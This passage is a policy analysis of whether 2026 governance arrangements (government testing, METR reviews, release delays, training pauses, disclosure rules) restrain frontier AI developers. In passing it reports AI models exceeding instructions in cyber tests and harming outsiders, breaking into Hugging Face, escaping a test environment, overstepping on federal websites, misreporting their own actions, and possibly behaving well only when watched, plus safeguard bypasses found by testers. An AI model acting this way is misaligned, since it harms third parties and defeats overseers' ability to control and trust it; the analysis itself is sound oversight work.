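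Such a test may have a purpose other than restraining the developer. If the government learns that a new model can break into a common type of software, it can repair its own systems before the model is released. This would make the country safer even if the developer released the model unchanged and on schedule.

### Flaws that government testers found

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described repairs they had made after government tests. OpenAI said CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that it had fixed both within one business day. AISI had also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and some of these reports led to changes. Anthropic had let both institutes attack several versions of the filters on its models. It said one method they found for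 bypassing the filters led it to restructure its safeguards.

Both companies want credit for cooperating, but their accounts are fairly specific. Their own staff had also looked for flaws and missed these, though they might have found them eventually. If OpenAI's engineers would have found the same two flaws a month later, CAISI's work spared users a month of exposure. The effect may have been larger, because CAISI combined ordinary software flaws with a weakness peculiar to AI agents, and few security teams know both fields well.

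OpenAI's repair is weak evidence of restraint, because the fix took only a day and the company had strong commercial reasons to make it. CAISI used early access to learn how the product worked but found the flaws in the released version, so early access did not keep them from reaching the public. Anthropic's restructuring probably took more work, so it is more likely to be a case where government testing changed a developer's conduct.

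One way to estimate what government testing adds is to have government and company teams test the same version of a model without sharing their results. If the government team finds ten flaws and the company's team finds eight of them, the government has added two. Those two could matter more than the other eight, since the flaws a company's team misses may be the ones a skilled attacker would use.

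AISI has also found behavior that no company can fix in a day. In August 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had exceeded its instructions during a test of the model's hacking skills. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, then its standard practice, so the testing itself put outsiders at risk. AISI has since changed that practice.

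Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training had improved the models or they had become more aware of being evaluated. If they were more aware, even testers with the final version and plenty of time could mistake good behavior under observation for a successful fix. Still, AISI was willing to publish findings that embarrassed a company whose consent it needs.

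### AISI's loss of access in autumn 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, for approved partners only, and AISI was not among them. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to AISI while giving access to similar American organizations. It was reportedly the first time Anthropic had left AISI out since the institute started testing the company's models before release. At this point the decision looked like the company's own, and the article described fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers.

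On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report. Anthropic appeared to have complied. When it announced the launch of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners, so the government was already involved by September 1. It is unclear exactly when the White House made its request.

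The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". But AISI had tested several earlier Anthropic models before their release. Perhaps American testers had gone first each time and finished early enough for AISI to test the models before release. With Mythos 5.1, American partners were using the model before AISI could test it.

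The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had reversed the request after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says the reversal also covered Google DeepMind's models. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026) says it left developers free to share models with AISI without coming into conflict with the administration. Proving that testing resumed would require a record of AISI testing a later model before its release, because permission alone does not show this.

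American testers were losing independence at about the same time. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the national cyber director and one other official. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited the same two officials to help manage the center. The national cyber director's office could therefore influence both the American tests and when Britain could start its own.

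This episode is poor evidence that developers wanted to avoid British testing. Anthropic had accepted it for several earlier models and would probably have done so again if the White House had not intervened. If so, the overlapping arrangements did change Anthropic's conduct, but in the wrong direction, because one government's arrangement displaced another's. AISI's access had always depended on the companies' consent, and it turned out to depend on the US government's as well. Anthropic had good reason to treat a request from the US government as an order, since that government had recently removed two of its models from the market.

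Losing AISI's tests did not visibly slow releases. On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. These were among the models that the White House had reportedly asked the companies to withhold from AISI (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). If either company had considered AISI's tests a condition for launching, it should have waited or explained why it could launch without them. These launches are therefore some evidence that the tests informed the companies but gave AISI no power over their release schedules.

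Interrupting a rule can show what effect it had, but this interruption was a weak test. It lasted about six weeks, the companies may have set their launch dates before it began, and other outsiders were still testing. METR published a summary of its pre-deployment evaluation of Opus 5.5 on launch day, so Anthropic had not abandoned outside testing when it lost one tester, though METR may have started its evaluation before the White House made its request.

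### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic that autumn went far beyond testing a model. Its staff spent eleven weeks there, until October 29, studying how much AI was accelerating the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic let it use models for free. This access deserves full marks for depth, but it gave METR no power over any release.

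The grade for publication is lower. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That is a real safety concern, since faster rivals would add to the race, but a company protecting its trade secrets would give the same reason.

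METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, but they can't weigh it themselves. METR's estimate from benchmark scores ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. A reader who suspects that the true figure is near the bottom of that range can't check whether the redacted evidence rules that out.

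Redactions don't always matter so much. Sato, writing for METR about its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, listed what the report had left out, such as longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said none of it affected the conclusions. The report's timing was a weakness, however. METR gave OpenAI an interim version on August 1, only six days before the launch, which left little time to fix anything serious.

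Deep access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private risk reports. In the public report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the level at which its policy requires stronger precautions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

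METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, and five days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

METR may have influenced that decision. Anthropic had the right to redact the review, so it presumably read METR's criticism before the public did. But three more months of data had come in since August, and the planned share sale gave Anthropic a separate reason to disclose the result. Evidence that Anthropic had drafted the decision before METR sent its comments would count against METR's influence. A draft that still put the company below the threshold, followed by a revision that cited METR, would be strong evidence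 for it.

METR's record gives some reassurance that a tester who depends on a company's invitation can still be critical of it. METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey the report relied on provided little evidence. Anthropic let METR back in that August. In an earlier pilot, METR (2025) saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a risk report and could comment on what the company chose to redact. But METR also warned after that pilot that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review. Its reviews are therefore more reliable when the company cooperates in good faith.

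### Evaluators who work inside the company

Anthropic has since made this kind of access more regular. In a November 30 essay, Amodei said the company had embedded outside evaluators, including METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that they have "employee-like access" to its models.

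Embedded evaluators can study a model while its developers are still changing it, instead of having only a few days to test it before launch. They may also hear staff argue about whether a safeguard is ready, which could show whether a rule affected a decision. But Anthropic chose these evaluators and can end the arrangement. Accenture also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic, so it has more to lose from a dispute than a nonprofit that accepts no payment.

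Closer cooperation can even leave the public with less information. If an embedded evaluator reports a flaw informally and an engineer quickly fixes it, the model is safer, but people outside the company may never see a record of the report or the fix. An evaluator who was free to publish could at least report how many flaws it found, how many of them the company's own staff had missed, and whether the company delayed any launch to fix them.

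## Delayed and withheld releases as an indicator

A delayed launch looks like better evidence of restraint than outside testing does, because a company can host testers and still launch on schedule, while a delay makes customers wait and may let a rival catch up. But developers held models back before almost any of the current rules existed.

### Delays before the rules

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but declined to publish the full version because people might use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. No pledge or safety framework required OpenAI to withhold the model, and some critics called the decision a publicity stunt.

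OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, four months before the White House commitments. Between training and release, more than fifty outside experts looked for ways to make the model misbehave. According to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4, forecasters the company consulted expected that delaying the release another six months would ease the race between developers, but OpenAI released the model without that delay.

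OpenAI once waited about nine months to release one model and seven to release another when almost nothing obliged it to. Anyone who credits the rules with a six-week delay in 2026 therefore has to explain why the company would not have waited at all without them. Competition might explain it, since OpenAI sold no language models in 2019 and the commercial race began in earnest only with ChatGPT in November 2022, when GPT-4 was already in testing. A short delay may take more restraint today than a long one did then, so the length of a delay is weak evidence by itself.

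### Two models that the government took off the market

The Commerce Department caused the most severe disruption to a developer's plans in 2026. On June 12, it applied export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two released models. Anthropic restored them nineteen days later, on July 1.

*Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, an article in the technology business newsletter Stratechery, accepts that Anthropic had good reason to release the models cautiously, given their skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. But somebody apparently bypassed the safeguards soon after the release, and the article calls what happened next "somewhat unclear".

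The baseline needs little estimation in this case because Anthropic was already offering the models before the order. Without the order, it would almost certainly have kept offering them, though it might have tightened the safeguards on its own after the jailbreak. The order therefore changed what Anthropic did. Sceptics would still attribute that change to the government's existing powers rather than to the patchwork of overlapping arrangements.

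Outsiders also couldn't tell what would end the withdrawal. On its seventh day, *AI #173* put the chance that it would be over by July 1 at slightly under 50%. A close observer could probably have made a better guess if a published test had decided when the models could return. Mowshowitz also doubted that a clean fix was possible, because attackers and defenders use the same coding skills. On this view, Anthropic could either allow requests that draw on those skills or remove most of the model's ability to write code.

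### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the order, the US government asked OpenAI to slow the release of its next model. The request came out of conversations with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch.

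Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI's public statement of June 26 was milder. It described a limited preview for trusted partners whose participation OpenAI had shared with the government, as quoted in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). The difference matters because officials can refuse a customer only if their approval is required.

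OpenAI expected the preview to last a couple of weeks. It said such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks. A company has little reason to object to a process it chose itself, so the objection supports the view that the request caused the delay.

It is harder to establish why OpenAI agreed. It said the preview was the best route to a broad release within weeks, while it worked with the administration on the framework that the June executive order called for. That statement is consistent with wanting influence over the framework and with fearing the treatment Anthropic had just received. OpenAI promised more testing during the preview but named no flaw that it had to fix before the broad release. As far as its statement shows, the delay affected who could use the model during those weeks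 but did not change the model itself.

### OpenAI's training pauses

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that on August 7, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming Astra model had critical cyber capabilities.

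*OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026), from the Chinese news agency Cailian Press, explains that a model reaches the "Critical" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI suspended any work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls.

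On August 18, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* adds that the largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, aiming to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. It estimated that this would take extra computing power equal to about 20 percent of the computing it monitored.

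Of the 2026 cases, the August pause is the most likely to have resulted from a company's safety framework. OpenAI named the threshold and restricted only work on Astra and stronger models, as one would expect if the threshold was the reason. In February, by contrast, it had interpreted the same framework narrowly and released GPT-5.3-Codex.

But OpenAI also cited the Hugging Face attack, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) presents the pause as a response to an unreleased model's escape from its test environment. The attack could have led OpenAI to add the new monitoring even if it had no framework. If OpenAI wrote a security plan for Astra before July that already tied its precautions to the Critical level, that would suggest the framework was the reason.

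The August pause also did little to delay releases that customers were expecting. Liu (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that Altman still expected new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones. GPT-6 Astra came out in September.

Liu also reports that some online commenters thought the pause was marketing, while others suspected that "safety" might become the standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Investors were meanwhile disappointed by OpenAI's growth. Its revenue had risen 18 percent in a quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Such pressure makes a genuine pause more expensive. It also gives a company more reason to disguise a failed run as a safety pause, and outsiders can't easily tell one from the other.

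OpenAI halted training of its latest models again on September 25. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company had disclosed hours earlier that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. In one case, agents collected freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", but gave no date or measurable test.

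These incidents had happened over the summer, so the halt came much sooner after their disclosure than after the incidents themselves. OpenAI may have realized only in September how serious they were, or it may have reacted to the publicity. Opinion in the industry had also shifted. Earlier that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had called for slower progress, and Altman had responded favorably. But the federal government was not pushing for a halt. President Trump told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

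### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Three days after that halt, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version of the model it had launched earlier in September. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that the release was planned for October and that OpenAI expected a major improvement, especially on tasks the model handles without human help.

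OpenAI made this decision itself, after its researchers raised concerns. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence in finishing tasks against unauthorized behavior. Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within what the user had authorized and how it reported its own actions.

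Of the 2026 cases, this one offers the most specific evidence that a test result stopped a launch. But OpenAI set the bar itself, and in the comments reported, Jain cited neither a threshold in the Preparedness Framework nor an outside commitment. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026), but said that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it peculiar that anyone would debate whether to withhold it. On that view, a sensible company would have done the same without any rules.

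The timing suited OpenAI in one respect, because the news came a day before a White House meeting with AI executives, when the industry wanted to look responsible. But The Wall Street Journal broke the story, so OpenAI may not have chosen the day. It is also unclear how much the delay hurt OpenAI commercially. The company had just launched three other GPT-6 models, so it had new products to sell while it worked on this one, and it released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Customers probably waited only weeks for an improved Astra.

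### Anthropic's three delays

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes three separate decisions at Anthropic, although several news reports based on the essay on November 30 described a single six-week pause. Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It also held back the general release of some new models until it had improved the filters that catch misuse. And it limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls, according to the passages Johnson quotes.

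Limits on internal use matter because a developer that withholds a model from customers loses revenue but can still use the model to build the next one, so its research slows little. Anthropic said it would try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help train its successors, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage on pretraining, which says that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of security and alignment than it had at the time and denies that any incident, or credible suspicion of one, prompted the decision. Rumors were circulating that weekend about an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption, but *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described them as unconfirmed, and some experts thought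 them overblown.

No published rule seems to have required the pretraining delay. Anthropic had already dropped its general promise to pause, and the automated-research threshold it declared met in November didn't require a pause. Its policy still promises a delay if the company is well ahead of everyone else, but Anthropic was probably not relying on that clause. Amodei justified calling six weeks "very substantial" by saying that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

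If Anthropic pauses when nothing obliges it to, we should expect some pauses from it even without rules. This reflects well on the company, but it supports sceptics who doubt that the patchwork of governance arrangements restrains developers. The day before the announcement, one critic, CA23 (2026), had described such behavior in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, arguing that Anthropic means to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control and then use its lead for alignment research.

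Future rules may have mattered more than existing ones. Amodei presented the company's measures as first steps toward following the legislation he was proposing. Johnson notes that House Democrats, who had just won a majority, had named AI regulation as a top priority. A company that expects a law may adopt its requirements early, either to shape the text or to show that it can comply.

Estimates of how much the delay set Anthropic back vary widely. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened, according to Nolan. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut less than two weeks earlier. Investors evidently did not see a six-week delay as a serious loss, though a share price can rise for other reasons and does not measure a lead in research. A commenter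 on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one group of models and would use the computers for later stages of training anyway, in which case the delay set it back very little.

Another commenter pointed to the staff Anthropic was moving to safety work. Dozens of technical employees had already moved, and more than 100 others were to follow. These transfers are probably harder to pass off as part of a normal training cycle.

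Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effect on risk with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. The model's median estimate was that the pretraining delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continued. Lifland suspects that this estimate is slightly too low. The model also estimated that the 14-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of very rapid progress. These forecasts are highly uncertain, but they show how a six-week pretraining delay could postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

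### Which causes the dates support

| Case | Best-supported cause | What the dates can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models withdrawn, June 12 to July 1 | Legal compulsion | Whether Anthropic would have restricted the models itself after the jailbreak |
| GPT-5.6 preview, from June 26 | Government request | Fear of compulsion from a wish to shape the new framework |
| OpenAI's August training pause | Its own framework and the July attack | How much each contributed, and whether a training run was going badly |
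| OpenAI's September training pause | The incidents on federal websites | Concern about the incidents from concern about publicity |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 28 | OpenAI's own tests | Whether OpenAI would have accepted the same results before the summer's incidents |
| Anthropic's delays, November | Its own standards | Caution from expected laws or a convenient gap in its training schedule |

An outside commitment is not the best-supported cause of any of these delays. In the statements that reporters quoted, the companies cited their own standards, incidents or government requests, and didn't mention the Seoul commitments, the EU code or California's SB 53. Companies don't always list every reason, and a lawyer may have raised SB 53 in private. But the lack of any such mention somewhat weakens the case that these overlapping arrangements restrain developers.

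The Seoul commitments had been in place for two years and SB 53 for five months when this run of delays began in June. Rules that stayed the same can't by themselves explain why conduct changed that summer. The government's willingness to intervene, the models' abilities and the number of public incidents did change. The older rules may still have shaped the response. Without its framework, OpenAI would have had no Critical level to judge Astra against, and its reaction to the July attack might have been less strict or shorter.

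Mowshowitz (2026) similarly argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes accepts short-term setbacks to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. He adds that events sometimes force its decisions in ways that are not obvious from outside.

### Testing time cut short

Counting only delays makes developers look more restrained than they are, because a company that launches too early has no reason to say so. A fair assessment would also record how long testers had with each model.

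In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that staff and outside groups had recently been given only days to evaluate new models, down from several months. Some testers of the o3 model had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the work. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and had balanced speed and thoroughness well.

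METR's interim report on GPT-5 that August also reached OpenAI less than a week before the launch. Releases have since become more frequent, with three GPT-6 models in September 2026 alone. A short gap between releases leaves less time to fix the problems that tests find, but it doesn't prove that anyone cut testing, because companies can test one model while they launch another.

Testing time fell from more than six months for GPT-4 to under a week for some testers of o3, over the same two years in which most of the pledges appeared. Fiercer competition is a far more likely cause of this drop of about 96 percent than the pledges, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be a misleading measure of their effect. Without the pledges, the o3 testers might have had no time at all. Automation also makes days a poor measure of thoroughness, although it may not replace two months of people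 probing a model for unexpected abilities.

A rule with a fixed minimum would be easier to assess. Suppose a law guaranteed outside testers ten days. If most developers gave 20 or 30, the law would probably not be affecting them. If many gave exactly ten and almost none gave nine, the law would almost certainly be keeping some of them from giving less.

### When a delay counts as restraint

An ambiguous delay should barely change anyone's mind, as the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule showed. A delay is better evidence of restraint when an earlier planned release date is known, a rule is cited as the reason, the delay causes the developer a real loss, and something is changed before release.

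Outsiders can confirm that a release was delayed if they know the earlier date planned for it. GPT-6.1 Astra had such a date, and Altman said that OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6. By contrast, *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) relays Amodei's statement that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months for safety. Without a schedule that predates the decision, outsiders have to take the four months on trust.

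Even when the date is known, the length of a delay can overstate a framework's effect if other things are also late. Suppose a framework requires three more weeks of testing, and the company also needs two weeks to install enough computers to serve its customers. If it does both at the same time, the launch slips by three weeks, but the framework adds only one of them, because the installation would have delayed the launch by two weeks anyway.

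When a company cites a rule for delaying a release, the citation helps to separate the rule's effect from the company's ordinary caution, provided that the company cited the rule before or during the decision and that the delay covers what the rule covers. OpenAI's August pause meets both conditions, but its September decisions and Anthropic's November delays do not. The rule should also be specific enough that the company could have failed to meet it. "The bar" might be strict, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI changed it.

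A delayed or withheld release indicates restraint only if the company sacrifices something it values, such as revenue, computing power or its lead over rivals. OpenAI's estimate of 20 percent extra computing is useful because it quantifies the sacrifice. A delay may require little sacrifice if it coincides with a gap between training runs or with the launch of other products.

Finally, the company should change something before it releases the model. A developer that waits three weeks and then ships the same model with the same safeguards has at most given others time to prepare. OpenAI's new monitoring counts as a change. In the other cases, the changes to look for are better results from GPT-6.1 Astra's successor on the two evaluations that stopped Astra's launch, and better filters for Anthropic's withheld models.

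Anthropic's pretraining delay may soon become more informative. Amodei said the company could extend it if its safety and security work had not progressed enough by January. The planned start is now public, so observers could not mistake an extension for an ordinary gap in the schedule, and each extra week would give rivals more time to catch up.

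## Records and tests that could settle the question

Governments already have to decide whether to keep, tighten or repeal the patchwork's rules, so they can't wait until they are certain how well those rules restrain developers. If they overestimate the restraint, the public may depend on little more than developers' goodwill. They may also dismiss rules that work, and then repeal them or add stricter ones that cost a lot and achieve little more.

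How confident a government should be before relying on the patchwork depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that the patchwork restrains developers enough, *C* the harm from wrongly relying on it and *D* the harm from wrongly dismissing it. Relying on it has the lower expected harm if (1 − *p*)*C* is less than *pD*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *D*). If wrongly relying on the patchwork would do four times as much harm as wrongly dismissing it, a government should be more than 80 percent confident before relying on it. Even the dated internal memo in the earlier invented example, which raised an observer's confidence from 30 percent to 81, would barely be enough.

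How confident a government needs to be depends on the decision. Suppose Congress is considering whether to override state AI laws, and losing laws that work would do four times as much harm as keeping laws that don't. Congress should keep them if there is more than a 20 percent chance that they work. Requiring developers to keep dated records is less burdensome than keeping state laws that don't work, so a government needs even less confidence that the records will be useful.

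### Whether to wait for firm evidence

Several politicians, investors and researchers have argued that AI rules should wait for strong evidence of harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects examples. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, he said that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. The investor Martin Casado wanted lawmakers to keep to existing rules until they understood what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems. Seventeen researchers wrote that "highly committal policy" should require strong evidence of the risks. There is a good case for waiting, because a rule written before anyone understands a risk can burden developers without making people safer, and it may be hard to remove.

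Casper and colleagues reply that too high a standard of proof can prevent governments from getting the evidence they need. They point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies also called for more research while delaying regulation. Companies can abuse the argument for more research, as this history shows, without the argument being wrong.

Their distinction between substantive and process rules is more persuasive. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules govern how they do it, for example by requiring risk assessments or incident reports. Ignorance about AI risks can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce information. Newsom's decisions fit this distinction fairly well. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which consists mostly of process rules.

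The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest, and mostly about whether governments should force companies to produce evidence. The seventeen researchers also called for incident reporting and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues complain that the researchers gave regulators no particular role in either.

Developers hold most of the evidence about whether governance arrangements restrain them. Outsiders see the launch date and the published framework, while the developer has the original schedule, the full test results and the messages in which staff argued about them. If governments demanded proof before they required disclosure, a developer could prevent the question from being settled by withholding that evidence. Casper and colleagues recount that after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in February 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a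 report on what had caused them.

Some of the evidence may never exist, because lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing that an opponent could use in court. Unless a law requires developers to keep records, those that document dangers most carefully may therefore have the most incriminating files.

### Records and who can demand them

The most useful records would be dated release plans and decision logs, because they come closest to showing what a developer would have done without the rules. A plan that predates the safety tests shows when the developer meant to launch. A log can show who objected, which rule they cited and what changed afterward. Courts can order companies to hand over such documents in a lawsuit, and regulators can demand them in an investigation, but only if the documents exist. Legislators could require developers to write a release plan before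 testing begins and leave a sealed copy with someone outside the company.

Anthropic may soon have unusually full records, because its plan for the AI research threshold includes logging all critical AI development. But the records would belong to Anthropic. Zinner explains that the system is meant to catch security threats and misconduct by staff or models, so the logs might not show why a launch was delayed.

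Notices of framework changes show which promise a developer weakened, and when. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a materially changed framework, with a justification, within 30 days of the change, so a company can change its rule, launch a model and justify the change afterward. Gallagher lists the lack of any barrier to weakening commitments among the main gaps in current law. Advance notice would reveal more. If a change took effect only 60 days after notice, a developer that wanted to loosen a safeguard for next week's launch would have to postpone the launch or openly break the existing rule.

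Incident reports can show whether a promised safeguard was in place when something went wrong, and how quickly the developer responded. California already requires them, and New York will from January. President Trump's AI task force said on October 9, 2026, that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times. But California keeps individual reports confidential and will publish only anonymized totals, so outsiders won't be able to match an incident with a later delay. A rising total could also mean developers have become better at noticing incidents.

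Whistleblowers can describe events that no document records, such as an executive overruling a safety team in conversation. Courts and legislatures can summon only the witnesses they know about, so they depend on other employees to come forward voluntarily. SB 53 tries to protect those who do by forbidding retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers. A witness may have a grievance or know only part of the story, so testimony is most useful when it leads investigators to a dated document.

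Regulators can also obtain documents that companies wrote for their own use. California's attorney general can investigate breaches of SB 53, the European Commission can request information from providers of general-purpose models, and the US Federal Trade Commission can demand documents if it suspects that a company misled consumers. Such investigations usually begin with a suspected breach, so the documents will overrepresent failures. Regulators also keep much of this material confidential.

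Courts could help by comparing a developer's precautions with those of its peers. Casper and colleagues surveyed Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, Britain and the United States in February 2025 and found no law that specifically provided for such comparisons.

### What a securities filing can prove

A company that sells shares to the American public has to disclose its important risks, and investors can sue if the disclosure is false or misleading, so the company has a reason to be more careful in a securities filing than in a blog post. Anthropic's filings in autumn 2026 show that such a document can reveal a lot about safety but may reveal little about restraint.

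On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until after it had happened. On November 2, it admitted that this had already happened and said it might "imminently meet" its AI research threshold. On November 10, Anthropic declared the threshold met in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner compared the versions and found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The share sale therefore probably made the decision public sooner, though Anthropic had said it planned to publish more about the acceleration.

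The filing is good evidence that Anthropic had made the determination, but weaker evidence that the determination was right. A company can be liable for hiding a risk but seldom gets into trouble for overstating one, so Anthropic may have exaggerated the risks it listed. Anthropic also didn't identify the future models behind the determination or say how much acceleration it expected, and METR could not publish the company's forecasts because Anthropic had redacted them. An investor would struggle to prove such a statement false.

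The filing doesn't show that meeting the threshold changed Anthropic's conduct. Anthropic told investors it was still "evaluating the implications". Its later filings could be more useful, because a listed company has to report its results regularly and explain large changes in revenue. If a safety delay substantially reduces Anthropic's sales, the explanation should appear there, perhaps with a figure. If the company never mentions the delay, investors can infer that it probably cost little.

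A filing can also mislead readers about what a company will do. Mowshowitz read the October version as ruling out a unilateral slowdown, but a month later Anthropic postponed pretraining on its own. Mowshowitz had also suspected that the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, which might explain the difference. Or the postponement may have set Anthropic back so little that the company didn't consider it a slowdown.

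### Outside reviewers with inside access

Some researchers want independent reviewers to examine records that companies will not publish. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose that an outside party check whether a developer follows its own framework. They distinguish this from an adequacy review, in which the reviewer judges whether the framework and the company's implementation of it are good enough to control the risk. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report was closer to an adequacy review.

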